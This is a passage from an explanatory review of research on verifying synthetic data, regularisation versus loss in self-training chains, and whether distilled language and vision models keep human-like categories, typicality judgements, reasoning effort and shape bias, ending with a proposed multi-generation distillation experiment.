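The result fits other work on checking synthetic data. In 2025, Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and others argued that training on more and more generated data requires verification. Guo and colleagues describe their finding as a phase transition, a sharp change in outcome at a certain quality of verification. They also cite 2024 work by Gillman and others, in which corrections based on expert knowledge made self-training loops exponentially more stable.

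A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a verifier passes a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones. Then

odds of a correct answer after filtering = odds before filtering × a/b.

If a teacher is right 60% of the time and the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, 69% of the answers that pass are correct. If the student learns this proportion exactly, a second round raises it to 77%. The proportion stays the same if the verifier passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and falls if it passes wrong answers at a higher rate, perhaps because they sound more confident. If students also make mistakes, the verifier has to pass correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones just to keep the proportion from falling.

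Verification protects only the properties that the verifier checks. Briesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that a self-training loop could keep its output correct while diversity declined. A correctness test does not favor rare correct answers over common ones, so a curated chain could solve problems reliably and still lose unusual ways of describing them. A filter based on meaning also cannot be expected to catch hidden traits such as the owl preference. To keep rare categories, developers would have to select for them deliberately or return to human text that contains them.

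### Regularisation or loss

One way to tell regularisation from loss is to check whether speakers can still express what they could before. *Wringed* means the same as *wrung*, so the change loses no meaning and leaves learners one fewer exception to memorise. English has gone through many such changes, and both people and models tend to keep the irregular forms of common verbs. Regularisation is the clearest human-like change in the self-training chains. The early rise in compositionality may be another, if it holds up with more runs.

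The later fall in compositionality is a loss, because the models also became worse at interpreting new combinations. The disappearance of clefts and rhetorical questions is probably a loss too, although writers can sometimes achieve the same purpose with other wording. People also drop distinctions when no one needs to understand them, so this part of the process isn't unique to models. But speakers would normally notice if they could no longer make themselves understood, and these chains had no equivalent check.

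A change that resembles human language change can still make a model's text less like human text. Verb regularity began at 0.62, almost exactly the level of human text, and moved further from that level with every later generation, reaching 0.71 even with the task-based filter. The models seem to be biased toward regular forms, as people are, but without the influences that limit this bias in people, who hear irregular verbs from many speakers throughout their lives.

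The effect on categories is harder to judge. When a word disappears, a neighbouring word may take over its meaning, as *tuge* came to cover everything that moved horizontally, or the subject may stop coming up. Guo and colleagues counted words but didn't examine what the surviving ones referred to. Asking each generation to name the 330 colours would show whether its categories had merged, and whether people would recognise the merged categories.

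## Are distilled models more or less like people?

To check whether a model's categories match people's, researchers need human judgements of the same items. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses three classic sets of judgements from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds, fruit and furniture. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for instance, is a more typical fruit than a squash.

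The team compared these judgements with embeddings from more than 40 language models. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. To recover each model's categories, they used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of compact groups. They scored how well these groups matched the human categories on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means a match no better than chance.

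At their best layers, the models scored about 0.55, so they capture broad human categories fairly well. Size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times larger.

The models did much worse on typicality. The team checked whether the items closest to a category's name, such as "bird", were also the ones people rated most typical. BERT's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.38, but most models built to generate text were below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best were usually worse at typicality than the input layer.

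These figures measure how models represent words internally, which may differ from how they answer questions. The method also needs access to the embeddings, so the team couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

### When "more efficient" means less human

Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress their categories more aggressively than people do. Their measure is

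L = I(X;C) + β·(average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category).

I(X;C) is complexity, which is higher with many small categories than with a few large ones. The distances are between embeddings, and the team set β to 1. A lower L counts as more efficient, and the models' groups had a lower L than the human categories at every number of groups the team tried.

The comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses groups that make these distances small. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6. K-means puts the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal. Each animal is then 0.5 from the centre of its group, so the average squared distance is 0.25. People would put the robin with the penguin, as birds, and the bat with the seal, as mammals. Each animal is then 2.5 from the centre of its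 group, so the average squared distance is 6.25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so L is 1.25 for the model's groups and 7.25 for people's. If the model had placed the two birds close together and the two mammals close together, people's groups would have had the lower L.

A low L therefore means that categories fit how the model represents similarity. The high L of human categories is good evidence that people judge similarity differently from the model, but weak evidence that their categories are inefficient for people.

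This is why the result doesn't conflict with the finding that human colour naming is close to optimal on the IB measure. In the colour research, the distances between colours come from human perception, and accuracy is how much a listener learns from a word. Shani and colleagues had no equivalent record of what a listener needs to know about fruit or furniture, so they used compactness instead. A student that reorganised its categories to lower L would move towards the model's similarities and probably away from people's.

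### Reasoning students and human effort

To find out what distillation changes, researchers have to compare students with their teachers, and preferably also with similar models that had no such teacher. Comparing existing models with people isn't enough. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons for reasoning. The title contrasts two Chinese idioms, one about a person who copies how others walk and forgets how they used to walk, and the other about a student who surpasses the teacher.

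Earlier work had found that reasoning models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. Hu and colleagues tested whether this match persists after distillation. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and the six students were Qwen and Llama models trained on its written reasoning. For comparison, the team used six instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. The problems included arithmetic, formal logic and everyday judgements about causes. For each model, the team correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote with the logarithm of people's response times.

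| | Average accuracy | Correlation with human response times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| Distilled students | 90.0% | 0.34 |
| Comparison models | 85.7% | 0.53 |

The students were more accurate than the comparison models, but their effort matched people's less well. People themselves got 85.5% of the problems right.

The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that students write more on everything, regardless of difficulty. But a constant multiplier can't explain the weaker correlation, because

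log(2.44·C) = log C + log 2.44,

and adding the same amount to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. The students must also have changed which problems they spent most effort on.

A second measure, which looks only at differences between problems within each task, gives a rough idea of what they lost. R1's correlation with people on this measure was 0.52. If a model resembled people only through what it shared with R1, its correlation with people would be about

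(its correlation with R1) × 0.52.

For the students, this gives 0.32 × 0.52 ≈ 0.17, close to the measured 0.21. For the comparison models, it gives 0.39 × 0.52 ≈ 0.20, well below the measured 0.38. The comparison models therefore resembled people in some ways that R1 did not, and the students lacked most of that resemblance. The students had also not become more like R1, although they had trained on its reasoning.

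Hu and colleagues suggest that R1 learned to adjust its effort because reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers, while its students learned to reproduce every token. This is plausible, but the team trained no models to test it. They chose instruction-tuned models for comparison rather than the raw pretrained ones, so the table isn't a strict before-and-after measurement.

The study measures a difficulty profile, not categories. A student model's profile could differ greatly from people's even if the model sorted animals exactly as they do.

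### Shape and texture

Matched comparisons of categories are rare, and no one seems to have published one that measures typicality in a teacher and its students. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared students' internal similarities with their teachers' but not with people's. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compares compressed language models, including DeepSeek's distilled models, with recordings of brain activity, but doesn't study the effects of distillation systematically.

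There is more evidence about vision, especially about shape bias. The usual test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin texture of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of "cat" or "elephant" answers that match the shape, which here is "cat". People mostly follow shape, while many image networks mostly follow texture.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a student can inherit a teacher's shape bias. The teacher had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture a poor guide to what was in the picture. The student, a smaller network, saw only ordinary photographs and the teacher's label probabilities for them.

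| | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.81 | 60% |
| Student trained without the teacher | 0.21 | 70% |
| Student, low weight on the teacher | 0.26 | 71% |
| Student, high weight on the teacher | 0.50 | 61% |

So a student can move about halfway to a more human-like teacher without seeing the pictures that made the teacher that way. In this case, it also lost nearly all of its accuracy advantage over the teacher. With the lower weight, accuracy held up but the shape bias barely changed.

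Architecture also mattered. A vision transformer teacher had a shape bias of about 0.62, but its student, a different type of network, stayed at 0.20. Ojha and colleagues think current methods can't overcome the difference in inductive biases between the two types.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, obtained a similar shift using a teacher trained on data from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so captures edges more reliably than textures. The students learned from ordinary colour photographs, one using the original labels as well as the teacher and the other using the teacher alone. Both moved substantially towards people on the shape test. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7% with the labels and to 53.5% without them.

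The teacher had no data on human judgements, so this human-like trait was a by-product of what its camera recorded. A student can become more like people in one respect and worse at naming what people see in a photograph.

Shape-bias scores also depend on the test pictures. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that every model's shape bias rose when the background texture was less prominent. With the study's redesigned pictures, all the models followed shape more often than texture. Comparing a teacher and student on the same pictures avoids some of this problem. Even then, as Kihara and colleagues point out, the test measures which cue a network follows more often when shape and texture conflict, not how much it relies on each.

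### People as teachers

Developers can also put human judgements directly into the training data. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on soft labels based on the share of people who chose each class.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a network's probabilities predict people's answers, so lower is better. For three types of network, extra training on the original labels gave values from 0.42 to 0.51, while extra training on people's soft labels gave 0.27 to 0.29. Giving every picture in a class the same average soft label helped less, at 0.36 to 0.37, so part of the benefit came from learning which particular pictures divide people.

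Single answers drawn at random from people's responses worked about as well as the full proportions, which suggests that enough sampled text could also pass on a teacher model's uncertainty.

Collecting many human answers for every training picture is expensive. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a teacher model to get much more use out of a limited set of human judgements. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work's publication in *Nature* that November.

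The human data were 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who saw pictures of three objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854, and chose the odd one out. The team adjusted the internal features of a large vision model, SigLIP, until its choices and its uncertainty better matched people's. Its agreement with human choices rose from 44% to 62%. The estimated ceiling was 67%, because people don't always agree with each other.

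For each of ten million new sets of three photographs, this adjusted model then computed the probability that each pair was the most similar. It did this by applying a softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, to the pairs' similarities at a temperature of 1. If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 3, the dog and a car 1, and the cat and the car 0.5, the pairs get probabilities of 82%, 11%, and 7%. Student models trained to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

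The team also ran the same procedure with the original SigLIP model as the teacher, without the human adjustment, to show what distillation does by itself. The table shows how often models agreed with the majority of people on new sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, where guessing would give 33%.

| Student | Before distillation | After the ordinary teacher | After the human-adjusted teacher |
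|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small classifier) | 40% | 59% | 67% |
| ViT-L (large classifier) | 35% | 58% | 69% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| DINOv1 | 52% | 56% | 66% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% |

The ordinary teacher scored 50% on this test and the adjusted one 68%. Distillation from the ordinary teacher made most students more human-like, but DINOv2, which had started well above the teacher, fell to about the teacher's level. When all the pictures came from a single category, such as three dogs, DINOv1 also got worse after learning from the ordinary teacher, falling from 63% to 60%. Distillation can therefore make a student more or less like people, depending partly on whether the teacher is more human-like than the student was before.

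The two classifiers scored well above the ordinary teacher, so copying the teacher can't fully explain their results. The team's choice of pictures probably helped. Each training set had two pictures from one broad group and one from another, which emphasizes the distinctions people use in this test.

On these broad comparisons, a person agreed with the majority of the other participants only 62% of the time. All the students of the adjusted teacher did better, because they had learned from the judgements of thousands of people and had fewer individual quirks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training and answered a written question about the pictures, scored 61%, about the same as a person. A strong general model can therefore behave quite like people on this test, whatever its embeddings look like.

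Distillation from the adjusted teacher also made the students' uncertainty about a set of pictures correlate more strongly with how long people took to answer. For broad comparisons, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. In the reasoning study, the teacher matched people's response times well but its students didn't. One possible reason is that the vision students learned from explicit probabilities, whereas the reasoning students learned only from text, but the tasks and models also differ in many other ways.

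Average scores can hide changes within categories. After learning from the ordinary teacher, one student represented pictures of the same kind of object as less alike than before, apparently because it gave more weight to features like colour and style. The team picked the 200 pairs of pictures whose similarity differed most between this student and its counterpart from the adjusted teacher, and asked 49 people how similar the contents of each pair were. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the adjusted teacher's student and at −0.12 with those in the ordinary teacher's student. These pairs exaggerate the typical difference, but they show that a student can improve on broad categories and get worse on finer ones.

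Students trained directly on the human choices did less well. They overfitted the 1,854 pictures and usually became worse at learning new classes from a single example. So a teacher can make a small amount of human data more useful by applying it to many new items. But each student was only one step from the teacher, so the results don't show how long the human structure would last in a chain of learners.

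### An experiment that could answer the question

No published study seems to have tracked how closely models resemble people over several generations of distillation. An experiment could do so by starting one series of models from a teacher whose categories closely match people's, and another from a teacher whose categories are equally simple but in different places, for example colour words with all their borders shifted around the circle of hues. The second teacher is needed because almost any change in the students of the human-like teacher would make them less like people, so it would be difficult to tell random copying errors from a bias against human categories.

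Each teacher would write text that uses its categories, and a fresh copy of the same base model would train on that text and then write the text for the next copy. Running the chain for ten generations would make the results comparable with most human chains. At every generation, the researchers would compare the model with people on category borders (using NID), typicality rankings, odd-one-out choices and difficulty profiles.

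The human judgements should be new, because the classic ratings may have been in the base models' pretraining data. The researchers should test both the models' answers and their internal representations, since these can differ. They would also need to know how well people agree with each other on each measure, because a poor match between models and people could mean only that the measure is unreliable.

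The researchers should also vary three other things. The first is student size, because a result from small students may not apply to large ones. In the vision study, the largest of three classifiers started out the least human-like on broad comparisons and ended up the most human-like. The second is the transmission bottleneck, which could be 500, 5,000 or 50,000 passages per generation. The third is the choice of passages. The researchers could pass on all of them, a random selection, or only those from which a reader can work out which item the writer meant. A model could do most of the reading, but people should check a sample, because a model would bias the selection towards categories that are clearer to models.

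Combining two teachers, two student sizes, three bottlenecks and three filters in every possible way gives 36 conditions. With five chains per condition and ten generations per chain, this would require training 1,800 students. Changing one factor at a time from a standard set-up would require only seven conditions and 350 students, but it would not show, for example, whether a filter matters more when the bottleneck is narrow.

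The researchers would also need to predict how much human-likeness copying errors alone would remove. Suppose the first teacher's typicality ratings have a correlation of r with people's, and each student's ratings have a correlation of c with those of its own teacher. If the errors are random and unrelated to what people think, the expected correlation with people after n generations is

r·cⁿ.

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the predicted correlation falls to 0.54 after one generation, 0.35 after five and 0.21 after ten. If the measured correlation stays above this curve, something is pulling the students back towards people, and if it falls below, their biases are probably pulling them away.

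Every restart from the base model brings back what it learned from human text, which complicates the comparison with people. A control group of student models could train on the same amount of new human writing to show how far ordinary training moves the base model's categories. The researchers could also repeat part of the experiment with small networks not trained on human text, to distinguish biases caused by pretraining from those caused by the architecture.

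A further variation could test when to add human judgements. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers should train a model towards preferred behaviour before distilling it, because distillation removes rare behaviours that are then hard to restore. Training towards preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which for a single answer is

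β·log(new probability / reference probability).

Preference training penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. With β at 0.1, the penalty for raising an answer's probability to 10% is 0.23 if the reference model gives it 1%, but 1.15 if the reference gives it one in a million. Cha and Cho found that small language models earned less reward when they were distilled before this training rather than after it. They didn't measure human-likeness, but distillation might also make an unusual member of a category so improbable that later training struggles to recover it. The experiment could therefore train the first teacher on human judgements in some chains, and the last student on the same judgements in others.

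People's categories would also change if they were passed along a chain. A parallel chain of volunteers, with the same items and a similarly narrow bottleneck, would show which categories human learners end up with. A model chain could move away from today's English categories and still be human-like in the sense that people's biases would have led to the same categories.

If the chains from both teachers ended near people's categories, the students' biases would be human-like. If the chains ended near the same categories as each other, but not people's, those biases would differ consistently from people's. If each chain stayed close to its first teacher's categories, the choice of teacher would matter more than the students' biases for at least ten generations.
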